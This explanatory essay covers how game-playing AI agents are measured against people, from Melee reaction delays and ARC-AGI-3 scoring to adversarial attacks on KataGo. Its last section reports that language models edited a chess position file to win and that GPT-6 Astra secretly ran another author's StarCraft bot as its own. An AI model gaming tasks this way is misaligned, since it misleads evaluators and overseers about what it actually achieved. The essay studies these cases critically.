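The Melee agents that beat professionals in 2017 reacted in 33 milliseconds. A year later, Firoiu and colleagues tried to find out how well such agents could play with human reaction times.

The first experiments used standard learning methods to train agents on six Atari games with delays of up to 333 milliseconds. Longer delays significantly lowered scores in five of the games, and the results for Ms. Pac-Man were mixed. In Melee, agents training against the game's built-in AI also learned more slowly and earned lower final rewards as the delay grew.

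A delayed agent has to choose an action without knowing what the situation will be when the game carries it out. A Melee character can be in any of more than 300 states, such as jumping, crouching or recovering from a blow, and the best action depends heavily on which. The researchers let the agent see its own queue, which in principle told it all it needed to know. But it then had to learn what to do for every combination of game state and queue. With 54 possible actions, a queue of six multiplies the number of situations by

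54⁶ ≈ 25 billion.

People have the same problem when they return a tennis serve, and they seem to solve it by predicting the near future. In an illusion called the flash-lag effect, people see a moving object further along its path than it is. Firoiu and colleagues also gave their agents a way to predict, a neural network that estimated the next state of the game from the current state and the next action in the queue. Running the network six times gave an estimate of the game six steps later, when the new action would take effect.

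Prediction did not help against the built-in AI, and the agents that used it did slightly worse because the network slowed their training. But when the researchers trained agents with a four-step delay against one another, an agent that predicted all four steps beat agents that predicted two or none by a wide margin.

The final test was against Professor Pro, the top player in the United Kingdom, ranked 41st in the world.

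| Average delay | Prediction | Days of training | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 208 ms | None | 7 | 0 | 6 |
| 208 ms | Full | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| 242 ms | Full | 10 | 2 | 5 |

The faster agent of 2017 had done better against professionals of similar rank. Its speed probably explains part of the difference, but the first two rows of the table suggest another cause. The agents in those rows had the same delay, yet the one with prediction won three games after less than half as much training. Some of the lost performance therefore seems to have come from a weakness in the learning method, which a better method could partly repair. However, six games and eight games are very small samples, and the 2017 agent also trained with a different algorithm.

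A human-like delay can also require more computing power than is available. With a queue of nine actions, a delay of about 308 milliseconds, the prediction network was too slow to keep up with the game, so that agent couldn't play against people.

Agents for other games kept more of their advantage under such limits. In 2019, Max Jaderberg and colleagues at DeepMind published work on agents that played Capture the Flag, a team game, from the screen image in a version of the shooter Quake III. The agents won less often when the researchers reduced their aiming accuracy and reaction speed, but the researchers concluded that these advantages were only one factor in the agents' success. Strong human players won only 21 percent of games against agents trained with a built-in delay of 267 milliseconds.

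Peter Wurman and colleagues at Sony AI ran a similar test on Gran Turismo Sophy, a racing agent they described in 2022. It normally responded in about 23 to 30 milliseconds. They retrained it with delays of 100, 200 and 250 milliseconds, and all three versions set superhuman lap times. But these were time trials on a single track with no opponents, and a driver who knows where every corner is has little to react to. In Melee, where an opponent can attack at any moment, the same delay is likely to hurt performance much more.

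### Three agents with the same delay

A test with the online fighting game Blade & Soul showed that reaction time is only one way a program can outlast a person. *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Oh, Rho and colleagues, 2019) describes three agents trained for one-on-one duels lasting up to three minutes. The agents chose actions ten times a second, using numerical data that included both players' health, the distance between them and the time until each skill was available again.

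The researchers gave each agent a different style by varying its reward. The aggressive agent lost a little reward for every step the fight lasted and for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its reward gave more weight to its own health than to its opponent's. The third agent was in between.

Oh and colleagues delayed the agents' decisions by an average of 230 milliseconds, which they report as the average reaction time of the game's professionals. Both sides played the same type of character with the same skills. Two champions first tested the agents in as many games as they liked. Three other professionals then played the agents live at the 2018 world championship.

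| Style | Wins against professionals | Losses | Win rate | Win rate against another agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 11 | 1 | 92% | 59.5% |
| Balanced | 5 | 7 | 42% | 63.8% |
| Defensive | 5 | 5 | 50% | 63.2% |

The last column shows how each agent did in 1,000 games against a baseline agent without a special style. The aggressive agent did slightly worse than the other two in these games but far better against people. Since all three had the same delay, a difference in reaction time can't explain this.

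Interviews with the players suggest one reason. People often need short breaks between exchanges, and the aggressive agent attacked without pause. Constant attacks wouldn't tire another program. Oh and colleagues offer this only as a partial explanation, and the win rates against professionals come from 10 to 12 games each. But the explanation fits both columns of the table, and it points to an advantage that none of the usual limits would remove. A cap on the action rate, for example, might allow a tired person and a program that doesn't tire the same number of actions.

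It is less clear whether this makes the result unfair. Human players also attack relentlessly, and those who are fitter or calmer gain from it too. The result is good evidence that the agent could beat professionals, but rather weak evidence that it understood the fight better than they did.

### Is a completely fair contest possible?

The breaks are one of many differences between people and programs. Canaan and colleagues consider a contest unfair if circumstances that shouldn't affect the game substantially favour one side. It would be unfair, for example, to hand out chess pieces according to how much weight each player could lift. They name seven dimensions in which a contest between a person and a program can be fair or unfair.

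| Dimension | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Input | The information each side receives, and its form |
| Output | The available actions, and the speed, strength and precision of each side |
| Experience | Time spent playing this game and similar ones |
| Knowledge | Access to facts that others have compiled, such as tables of chess openings |
| Compute | Computational power |
| Psychological | The effects of fear, joy and mental fatigue |
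| Common sense | Knowledge from outside the game, such as that dragons are usually dangerous |

The limits described so far apply only to input and output, and even those limits are incomplete. A program that plays from pixels, for example, doesn't have the human eye's blind spots or blurred peripheral vision. The limits also leave out compute, which is hard to measure. One could compare the electrical power a program uses with the energy a person uses, but nobody can easily say how much of a brain's energy goes into playing the game.

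Some differences favour people. A person who sees a coin, a spider and a fire in an unfamiliar game can guess which to collect, which to attack and which to avoid. To have the same common sense, a program would need to know what people learn from living in the world. Canaan and colleagues conclude that complete fairness would require something essentially equivalent to a flesh-and-blood human, with a full history of human experiences.

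They also consider giving the person the program's advantages. Chess programs have used tables of openings and can try out lines of play, so perhaps the person should have notes and spare boards. If we keep adding aids, we could end up giving the person the whole program, and both sides would then play the same program's moves. Taking advantages away from the program has no natural stopping point either, because everything it does is calculation and a determined critic could call each part of it unfair.

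These arguments are convincing against the claim Canaan and colleagues have in mind, that a win in a fair game would show human-level intelligence. Most claims about a match are narrower, and a limit then needs to remove only the advantage that could otherwise explain the result. To show that AlphaStar planned better than MaNa, DeepMind had to remove the agent's advantage in unit control, but not its calm or its extra practice. Calm and practice may really improve a player's decisions, and a human champion would get credit for those decisions. The extra practice would matter if DeepMind had claimed that AlphaStar learned StarCraft as quickly as a person does.

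In the earlier example, where every professional had 45 to 55 points for mechanics, a fair test of decisions would need to bring the program's mechanics into that range. Whether it does so with a hand, a mouse or a line of code doesn't matter. In practice the range is hard to find because nobody can measure a player's mechanics directly, and the Blade & Soul result shows that designers can overlook a remaining advantage.

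Canaan and colleagues still see some value in unfair contests. They observe that after a program reaches an important milestone, researchers often build versions that depend less on fast reactions or human expertise. They also defend research that gives programs more convenient data than pixels. They wrote in 2019 that if every program had to play from pixels, progress in game-playing would have to wait until computer vision was essentially solved.

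### When the limits hurt the machine

A limit can also be too strict. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied an old distinction from cognitive science to AI. Competence is what a system knows or can do, and performance is what it does under particular conditions. A person who knows the answer but has a sore throat may perform badly in an oral exam.

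Firestone was mostly concerned with image recognition, where people often take a program's strange mistakes as proof that it sees nothing like a human. For example, programs confidently label some images as familiar objects when people see only meaningless patterns. But the program has to choose from a fixed list of labels, so it can't answer that the image is a pattern that slightly resembles one of them. In experiments, people given a similarly restricted choice often picked the same label as the program.

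Firestone recommends giving machines human limits, giving humans machine limits, or, where neither works, giving each a version of the task that suits it. The second option rarely comes up in arguments about games, although it could be informative. For instance, tournament organizers could give the professional a tool that controls units as precisely as the program does and see who wins.

Differences in speed and input can make an agent look more or less skilled than it is. AlphaStar's speed may have made its decisions in the December wins look better than they were. The Melee agent without prediction may have looked worse than it was, because it had a human delay but not the human ability to compensate for it. Gran Turismo Sophy had a handicap even without an added delay, because it changed its controls only 10 times a second. Competitive players' steering wheels and pedals register their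 movements 60 times a second, which allows much smoother steering.

The strictness of the limit affects what we can infer from wins and losses. A win under a limit stricter than any human one is stronger evidence that the program makes good decisions, but we learn very little from a loss, because the limit could be the reason. If the limit is too loose, a loss is more informative than a win. Critics who want to show that a program is weak at strategy therefore have reasons to choose a different limit from developers who want to show that it is strong. It would be useful to test a program under several limits, as DeepMind did for AlphaStar's action rate.

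A more convenient interface doesn't always help an agent. In *LiveCraft* (2026), a benchmark for agents in real-time open worlds, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower when it was given screenshots and ready-made action tools than when it had to press keys and move a mouse. One plausible explanation is that the screenshots in the first setup came from a spectator's view, which lacked the usual display of health and inventory and fitted poorly with the tools. A designer could easily handicap an agent this way while trying to help it.

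### Playing from the screen

The worry about computer vision is now out of date. *Lumine 2* (Zou, 2026) describes an agent that plays modern commercial games in real time, taking raw pixels as input and acting through a keyboard and mouse. It trained on more than 10,000 hours of play from 134 games and runs on a single consumer graphics card that it shares with the game. It took about 23 hours to finish the main story of Marvel's Spider-Man 2, and slightly longer, 23.7 hours, to finish that of Cyberpunk 2077. It also completed the main story of a Cyberpunk 2077 expansion that it had not seen in training.

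Zou reports that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck, and that agents repeatedly fail to remember what they have seen and to learn from experience during the game. The best reason for exempting programs from human-like limits was that, with a screen and a mouse, their scores would mostly reflect how badly they saw and clicked. If Zou is right, that reason no longer applies to such agents. But finishing a game's story is not a contest against people, so it doesn't show how an agent would do against a professional.

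Agents can still score much lower when they have to read the screen. In *LiveCraft*, agents used the same keyboard and mouse controls with different kinds of input. Adding the game's internal state to the screenshots raised all four reported scores by 2.3 to 17.4 points. Replacing the screenshots with a text description roughly doubled two of the scores and left another almost unchanged.

An agent that plays from the screen may still act faster than a person, depending on its design. The original *Lumine* (2025) planned 200 milliseconds of input at a time, divided into six steps, and could press a different set of keys in each. That allows 30 changes a second, or 1,800 a minute, far more than a person can make. *ZETA* (2026), which plays Grand Theft Auto with a gamepad, is closer to human timing. Its actions begin 200 milliseconds after the screenshot they respond to and cover the next 200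 milliseconds, during which its button presses can change only twice. If it takes a screenshot every 200 milliseconds, an event just after one screenshot won't be captured until the next, so the agent starts responding to events 200 to 400 milliseconds after they occur.

Some recent agents don't use the screen, and whether that matters depends on what their results are meant to show. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, October 2026) describes four agents that defeated the game's final boss after 27 hours and 605 deaths. The agents controlled their characters through a programming library and wrote 2,783 programs. Faldor and colleagues wanted to test whether general coding agents could pursue one goal together for more than a day, and a library is a reasonable interface for that test. The result would be poor evidence that the agents could play Minecraft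 with a mouse.

In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human team at League of Legends in 2026 under human-like limits. The model would watch the monitor through a camera, see no more than a person with normal eyesight, and react and click no faster than a human.

These terms address the main complaints about OpenAI Five, which read the game's data directly, and about AlphaStar's speed, so a win would be much easier to interpret. But "no faster than a human" could refer to an average click rate, which would let the program click slowly most of the time and much faster in fights, as AlphaStar could. The terms also don't limit the precision of each click, and accurate aim is an advantage in League of Legends. Teams in the game have five players, and if one model controlled all five characters, or five copies could exchange information instantly,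 the result would reflect perfect coordination as well as the quality of the program's decisions, even if every click came at human speed.

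## Can a score be designed to capture the intended skill?

Limits on speed and input address one explanation of a high score, that the program was faster than its opponents. A designer who wants the score to reflect a particular skill has to address the others too. The idea of construct validity comes from psychologists, who have the same problem when they test something nobody can observe directly, such as personality.

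*Measuring what Matters* (2025) describes several kinds of evidence for construct validity. A score meant to measure planning in a strategy game has face validity if the game looks like a reasonable test of planning. It has content validity if the tasks cover every important part of planning, such as building an economy as well as choosing when to attack. It has convergent validity if players who score well also do well on other tests of planning, and discriminant validity if it doesn't just track something else, such as reaction speed. AlphaStar's December wins had good face validity, since StarCraft obviously involves planning, but poor discriminant validity, because faster unit control would also have produced wins.

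Many AI benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure the intended skill. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 benchmarks for language models. More than half had a contested definition of the ability they tested, or no definition at all. Slightly under half came with no argument or data to show that they measured it. *The Benchmark Trap* concludes that many benchmarks are largely useless. That goes a little too far, because a benchmark can measure something well even if nobody has checked, though readers can't tell which of the unchecked ones do.

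Using more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* describes the hope that the flaws of individual tests will cancel out if there are enough of them, but this works only for flaws that are independent of each other. If ten tests of mathematical reasoning all reward memorised answers, averaging their scores reduces random error but doesn't remove the effect of memorisation.

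When a game-playing agent scores well, the usual explanations other than the intended skill are luck, memorised levels, a bug, a mechanical advantage, weak human players in the comparison, and help from the people who set up the test. Every design researchers have tried rules out some of these explanations but not others.

### Comparing agents with people on Atari

Points in one Atari game mean nothing in another, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

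normalised score = (agent − random play) ÷ (human baseline − random play).

The human baseline is the human result that researchers compare the agent with. An agent that plays no better than chance gets 0 percent, and one that matches the baseline gets 100 percent.

The result depends heavily on who the human was. Suppose random play earns 100 points in some game, the baseline player earned 1,100, and the world record is 50,100. An agent that earns 2,100 points gets

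(2,100 − 100) ÷ (1,100 − 100) = 200 percent

and sounds superhuman. Against the world record, it gets

(2,100 − 100) ÷ (50,100 − 100) = 4 percent.

Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, found world records for 58 games and put them on the usual scale, where 100 percent is a human baseline they describe as a beginner's. The median record was about 4,400 percent, while the median for Rainbow, a leading agent at the time, was about 200 percent. The researchers then tested an improved version of Rainbow with the world records as the baseline. Its median score was 3.1 percent, and it beat the record in 4 games.

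Toromanoff and colleagues also replaced the usual time limit of 5 or 30 minutes per attempt. They stopped an attempt only if the agent went five minutes without any reward, or after 100 hours. The usual limits gave agents much less time than people, who had set the records over several hours. In easy games such as Atlantis, the agent never died, so its score depended mostly on how long researchers let it play. All the good agents reached nearly the same total, and the small differences between them meant nothing. With a five-minute limit, Toromanoff and colleagues' agent had beaten no records.

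Without a time limit, though, the score depends more on stamina. The improved agent learned to play Asteroids indefinitely, while a person who could play just as well for ten minutes would eventually tire and lose. A superhuman score in such a game may therefore be a poor measure of skill from one moment to the next.

The five-minute rule also doesn't stop an agent from collecting the same rewards repeatedly. In Bank Heist, bonuses reappeared when the agent changed level, and it collected the same ones until time ran out. The rule didn't apply because the agent kept earning reward. Comparing its score with the world record did reveal the problem, because the loop earned far less than good play. The same comparison would not have revealed the problem in CoastRunners, where the boat's loop earned more than racing.

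A low score can also have more than one explanation. Many Atari agents train on rewards clipped to between −1 and 1, so that the same learning parameters work for every game. In Bowling, clipping makes a strike worth no more than a single pin, and an agent trained this way learned to avoid strikes. Its low score reflected the clipped rewards, so it is weak evidence that the agent couldn't have learned to bowl properly.

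World records are the right baseline for claiming that an agent plays better than any person ever has, but they are too strict for claiming that it plays competently. Probably no one could match all 58 records, since the record holders have specialised in particular games.

### Testing on unseen levels

An Atari game has the same levels every time, so an agent may do well because it has memorized those levels. Procgen, a set of 16 games that OpenAI released in 2019, generates new levels automatically. Researchers train an agent on some levels and test it on others. If it completes 95 percent of the training levels but only 60 percent of the new ones, the second figure is the better measure of its general skill, and the 35-point gap suggests how much it relied on memory.

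New levels from the same generator still share its regularities. In CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, the coin is normally at the right end of every level, so agents that had learned to run right instead of seeking the coin would have passed on a thousand unseen levels. Langosco and colleagues revealed the difference by moving the coin.

ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, two benchmarks in which the solver must infer the rule behind a few pairs of coloured grids, apparently had a similar problem. The organisers kept the test puzzles private, but the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) explains that a private set offers less protection if it closely resembles the public one. A developer can have a model write new puzzles, solve them and check the answers, then train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, little in the private set is new to the model.

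The foundation believes this has happened, deliberately or not. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3, when given grids of numbers, referred to the numbers by the colours the benchmark assigns them, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the colours. This is good evidence that the model had seen the benchmark's data in training, but weaker evidence about how much that raised the score.

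### Looking for the worst case

Unseen levels are mostly typical, so testing on them can miss rare situations in which a strong agent may fail badly. The best way to find those situations is to have someone look for them.

KataGo is an open-source Go program that plays far better than any professional. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program, the adversary, only on games against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak ones and moving to stronger ones as the adversary improved. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but it couldn't see the network's weights.

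The first successful adversary tricked KataGo into passing too soon, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the rules used for computer Go. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used about 0.13 percent as much computing power as KataGo's. The researchers then blocked early passes and trained another adversary, which lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured it. It won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo with enough search to be superhuman, and 72 percent when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

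Amateurs beat the adversary at Go, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No rating can put these players in order, because ratings only work if a player who beats a stronger opponent will usually beat a weaker one. Human experts have also learned the ring trick and used it to beat KataGo without a computer's help.

KataGo does beat professionals in ordinary games, but those wins are not good evidence that it soundly understands which groups of stones are safe, which is something amateurs learn.

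KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, and the new versions defended well against the original adversary. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new adversaries against these versions. They also tried a defence of their own, in which an attacker and a defender took turns training for nine rounds. The table shows how often the new adversaries won. According to the researchers, searching 64 positions per move is enough for superhuman play.

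| Defence | Positions KataGo examined per move | Adversary's wins |
|---|---|---|
| Attack examples in training, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Attack examples in training, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |

The adversary in the top row used a new trick that made KataGo give away two stones for nothing. The others used new versions of the ring. People find these attacks similar and about equally easy to handle, but KataGo had to learn to counter each one separately. Replacing its network with a different type didn't help either. Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is self-play training, which had probably left similar gaps in the Super Smash Bros. agent and OpenAI Five.

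A defended version that beats an old attack has passed a very easy test. Evaluators should retrain the attacker after every repair. Even then, a failed search for weaknesses shows only that nobody found one with that much effort.

### A human wins at Go, with a handicap

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo two games to one with a two-stone handicap in his favour. The title of PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* (September 2026) leaves out the handicap, which was the most important condition. Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026) explains that the organisers chose the handicap and the time limits to give both sides a roughly equal chance.

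The Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 reports in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) that Shin had five hours per game, then 30 seconds per move. KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. The handicap was worth about 17 points. Shin lost the first game and won the second by 4.5 points, so KataGo had made up about 12.5 points. In the deciding game, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), Shin started 18.5 points ahead and finished 11.5 ahead by avoiding fights and concentrating on secure territory.

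These margins exaggerate KataGo's superiority somewhat, because a player with a big lead can sensibly give up points for safety. But the match isn't evidence that Shin could beat KataGo on equal terms. The result was still notable because KataGo had previously dominated professionals given the same handicap.

The handicap is also a rather good way to measure the gap in skill. If organisers adjusted it until KataGo and a professional each won half the games, they could state the gap in points or stones, though this would take more than three games. A match on equal terms would only confirm that KataGo is better.

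### Measuring how quickly an agent learns

All of these tests measure how well an agent plays after training. François Chollet argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that intelligence is instead the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. If one student needs 50 hours to reach a certain level at chess and another needs 5,000, an exam at the end won't show the difference. A program that has played millions of games is like a student with almost unlimited time.

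Chollet later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, whose benchmark ARC-AGI-3 is designed to measure this efficiency directly. It has 135 small games that the foundation's own studio invented. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to work them out.

Many of the design choices are meant to rule out explanations for a high score other than the intended skill. Nothing in a game moves until the player acts, so fast reactions don't help. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar objects. The designers ran random play for up to a million steps to check that nobody could pass a level beyond the introductory one by luck. Of the 135 games, 110 are private. These are harder than the public games and work differently. Scores on the public games are weak evidence of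 skill, as the foundation showed by releasing a program that replays recorded human moves and gets 100 percent on all of them.

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the rule for each completed level:

level score = (human baseline ÷ agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15.

The baseline is the median number of actions among first-time players who completed the level. If their number is even, ARC Prize uses the less efficient of the middle two. Suppose five people finished a level in 14, 17, 20, 31 and 45 actions. The baseline is 20, and an agent that needs 25 actions scores

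(20 ÷ 25)² = 0.64.

With 40 actions it would score 0.25. With 10 it would score 4, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* would allow 1.32, because it squares the cap as well, but the accompanying text agrees with the documentation.)

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If the agent scores 1.15, 1.15, 1 and 0.64 on the first four levels and fails the fifth, its score for the game is

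(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 0.64) ÷ 15 ≈ 60 percent.

An agent that fails a game's last level can score at most 10 ÷ 15, or 67 percent, on that game, however efficient it was on the earlier levels. The total score is the average over all games.

Squaring heavily penalises trial and error, since an agent that takes ten times as many actions as the baseline gets only 1 percent. The cap is partly a defence against exploits. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an agent that finds a two-action shortcut through a level that takes people 20 actions. Without a cap, this level could outweigh the rest of the game in the score. However, the shortcut still earns the maximum score for the level, so the cap limits how much an exploit can raise the game's score without detecting the exploit.

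The rule has changed since the preview. The baseline used to be the second-best player, and no level could score more than 100 percent. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that in at least one level an unlucky early choice could rule out the best route, so a very fast baseline partly reflected luck. The changes raised scores by about half a percentage point. They also let an agent reach a total of 100 percent without matching people on every level, because very efficient play on one level can make up for weaker play on another.

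ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of the games, meaning that at least two testers finished each one. In its data for the 25 public games, people finished 145 of 342 attempts, or 42 percent, so a typical person would fail many of the games. The baseline for a level leaves out everyone who never completed it, so it is probably stricter than the median of all testers would be.

### GPT-6 Astra's result

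In March 2026, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 had the best score of any leading model, at 0.5 percent. The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic* reports that OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the new model's best score on the 55 games reserved for testing commercial models as 99.9 percent with one harness and 62.7 percent with another. A harness is the software that feeds a language model observations, stores its notes and carries out its actions.

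ARC Prize's Standard harness is the same for every company's models. It lets the model keep notes from one turn to the next, but the model must decide what to write in them. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's system for managing long tasks, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between turns and condenses long conversations. The table shows the scores at each level of reasoning effort, with costs rounded to the nearest thousand dollars.

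| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost | Provider Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

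The 99.9 percent figure is the best of six runs, but reporting the best makes little difference because the worst was 96.7 percent. The choice of setting matters a great deal with the Standard harness.

In the run that scored 98.6 percent, Astra also took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and on average 51.7 percent fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI to need far more exploration than people, even when it eventually solved a game. Instead, leading models tend either to misunderstand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person.

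### What the gap between the harnesses means

The same model scored 37 points higher when it kept its reasoning between turns. A person who forgot everything after each move except what was on a notepad would also learn a new game more slowly, but we wouldn't conclude that they were bad at working out rules. The human testers remembered their earlier moves without having to decide what to write down, so the higher score seems fairer to compare with theirs.

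The Standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because the Provider Adapter tests a company's memory software along with its model. Outsiders also can't see the reasoning that OpenAI's system preserves. ARC Prize originally planned to keep harnesses off its official leaderboard, but announced in its report on Astra that it would publish both results with clear labels. This is sensible, although it would have been better to settle the question before a model did so much better with one harness than the other.

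A harness can also contain the skill that the test is supposed to measure. Before launch, ARC Prize hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, then tried them on the other games. On a version of one game, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 percent. On another game, the model scored 0 with or without the harness. Its builders had apparently supplied a strategy that suited only some games. The Provider Adapter looks different, since Astra did well with it on nearly all of 55 private games.

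### What counting actions leaves out

ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an agent can consider thousands of possible moves before making one without changing its score. The Decoder warned at launch that this puts people and machines on different scales. People can also think before they move, but the human testers had about 20 minutes per game and would have run out of time if they had paused for long before every move.

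Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game, while ARC Prize estimates that it paid people $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they solved. It also calculates that the energy a brain uses during one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent if bought as electricity. These comparisons are imperfect, because a tester's fee mostly pays for time and the price of a model can fall quickly. A score for overall efficiency would have to include such costs, but a score for how much experience an agent needs can reasonably leave them out.

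The bonus also gave people no reason to save actions. Pressing a key takes almost no effort, so a person may try something just to see what happens, while a model would reason about it first. Astra used fewer actions, but some of that lead could come from this difference rather than from faster learning.

Experience from before the test is harder to account for. Chollet's definition concerns how efficiently a system turns experience into skill, but ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience gained during the game. A developer could train a model on thousands of similar invented games beforehand, and testing only the finished model can't rule this out. ARC Prize's report contains no evidence that OpenAI did this, and the private games are deliberately unlike the public ones. But six months passed between the March scores and Astra's release, and the foundation suspects that training on similar puzzles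 raised scores on its two earlier benchmarks.

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, greeted Astra's release with "Welcome to the AGI era", referring to artificial general intelligence. ARC Prize made a narrower claim, calling the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but noting that its games, unlike most of the real world, have fixed rules and definite goals. The score supports the narrower claim well. It is strong evidence that Astra can work out the rules of small, unfamiliar, turn-based games in no more moves than people need.

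### A procedure for designing a measure

These cases suggest the following steps:

1. Write down the claim before testing anything. "Plays better than professionals" and "plans better than professionals" need different tests.
2. List the other ways to get a high score, and find a test that would separate each one from the skill. For CoinRun, that meant moving the coin.
3. Choose human players who suit the claim, and report how much they had practised, what they were paid to do and how many of them failed.
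4. Keep some tasks private, and make them differ from the public ones in their rules as well as their details.
5. Score some players that clearly lack the skill, such as a random one, one that repeats the most profitable loop and one that replays a recording. If any of them does well, change the test.
6. Pay someone to find weaknesses, and let them try again after each repair.
7. Publish completion, actions, cost and harness separately, and watch some of the best runs before believing the score.

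## Do language-model agents do the same?

The CoastRunners boat found its exploit in the lagoon by playing one game over and over. A language-model agent starts a task with abilities it gained elsewhere, such as reading instructions, looking through files and writing programs. It may therefore find an exploit on its first attempt, without ever having received a reward for that task. Training is over by then, so it is too late to correct the reward. But a language model can also follow an instruction not to cheat, which the boat couldn't, and it often writes out reasons for what it does.

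### Winning at chess by editing the board

The best-known early demonstration used chess. In *Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, Bondarenko, Volk and colleagues (2025) at Palisade Research told several language models to win against Stockfish, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. A model that played normally was almost certain to lose. However, the command line the models used to enter moves also gave them access to the files that ran the game, including one that held the current position.

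Some models edited that file to give themselves a winning position. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in more than a third of its runs, though most of these attempts didn't win it the game. DeepSeek R1 tried in about a tenth. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are not reasoning models, tampered only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't succeed.

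A model that rewrites the position is credited with a win without playing better chess, so this is specification gaming. It is also close to reward tampering, since the file helped determine the winner. But the researchers gave the models a nearly impossible task and left the file unprotected, so we can't infer from these rates how often a model would cheat at something it could do honestly.

### The borrowed StarCraft bot

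StarSkirmish is a fan-made StarCraft: Brood War contest meant to show how well a language model can program a StarCraft player. Kotzer (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat*, explains that each model gets an hour to write a bot in C++, which then plays as Protoss on one of three maps. The model's slowness doesn't matter during a battle because the bot is playing. In Swerdlow's tests, language models had to control the game themselves, and none got past beginner level.

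On 2 October 2026, spectators watched GPT-6 Astra's bot lose repeatedly to bots written by people. Astra then downloaded Stardust, one of the strongest bots available, and ran it in place of its own. Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen created Stardust, a Protoss bot, in 2020. The contest's creator, Kai McPheeters, restored Astra's earlier code so that it wouldn't be "contaminated", and let Astra continue.

IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Tried to Win at StarCraft* (2026) calls the incident "alleged" and describes a debate over whether Astra was cheating or solving a problem. McPheeters's decision to undo the change is fairly good evidence that the swap happened and that the contest wasn't meant to allow it. It seems right to call this specification gaming, because the contest was to see which model writes the best bot, and Astra got a stronger entry without writing a stronger bot. In Astra's defence,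 programmers reuse other people's code all the time, and Kotzer doesn't mention a rule against it, but the contest has no point if models can enter an existing bot.

Astra was supposed to win, it was losing, and it could download files. Those facts explain the swap without an emotion, although a spectator wrote that Astra "got frustrated" and the headline repeats the idea. Blocking downloads or comparing entries with known bots would probably have prevented the swap.

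A few hours after restoring the code, McPheeters said that Astra could now beat top-tier bots, which would be more impressive than its result with Stardust. But if Astra had read Stardust's code and kept its notes, restoring its own code wouldn't have removed what it had learned.

Other contests offer some of this help openly. In *LLM Skirmish*, where models also write scripts that fight each other, every model gets two example strategies. Each tournament has five rounds, and from the second round on, models can study logs of the previous one. The organisers expect models to borrow from the examples. They can also check whether a model's later scripts are better than its first, which would suggest that it is learning from the matches.

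### Warcraft without a picture

*ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* (Downing, 2026) reports that in October, Astra finished the game's starting area for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying. It played on a private server through an open-source program called agent-wow. Astra read the messages that the server sends to a player's computer and never received an image of the game.

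The interface gave Astra detailed information about the game. 林 (2026) reports in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！GPT-6 Astra 讀網路封包通關《魔獸世界》獸人區* that Astra wrote code to interpret 28 kinds of server message. It took the details of each quest, such as who gives it and where the enemies appear, from the server's database files. Astra had no tool for planning routes, so it wrote one that used the server's map of walkable ground.

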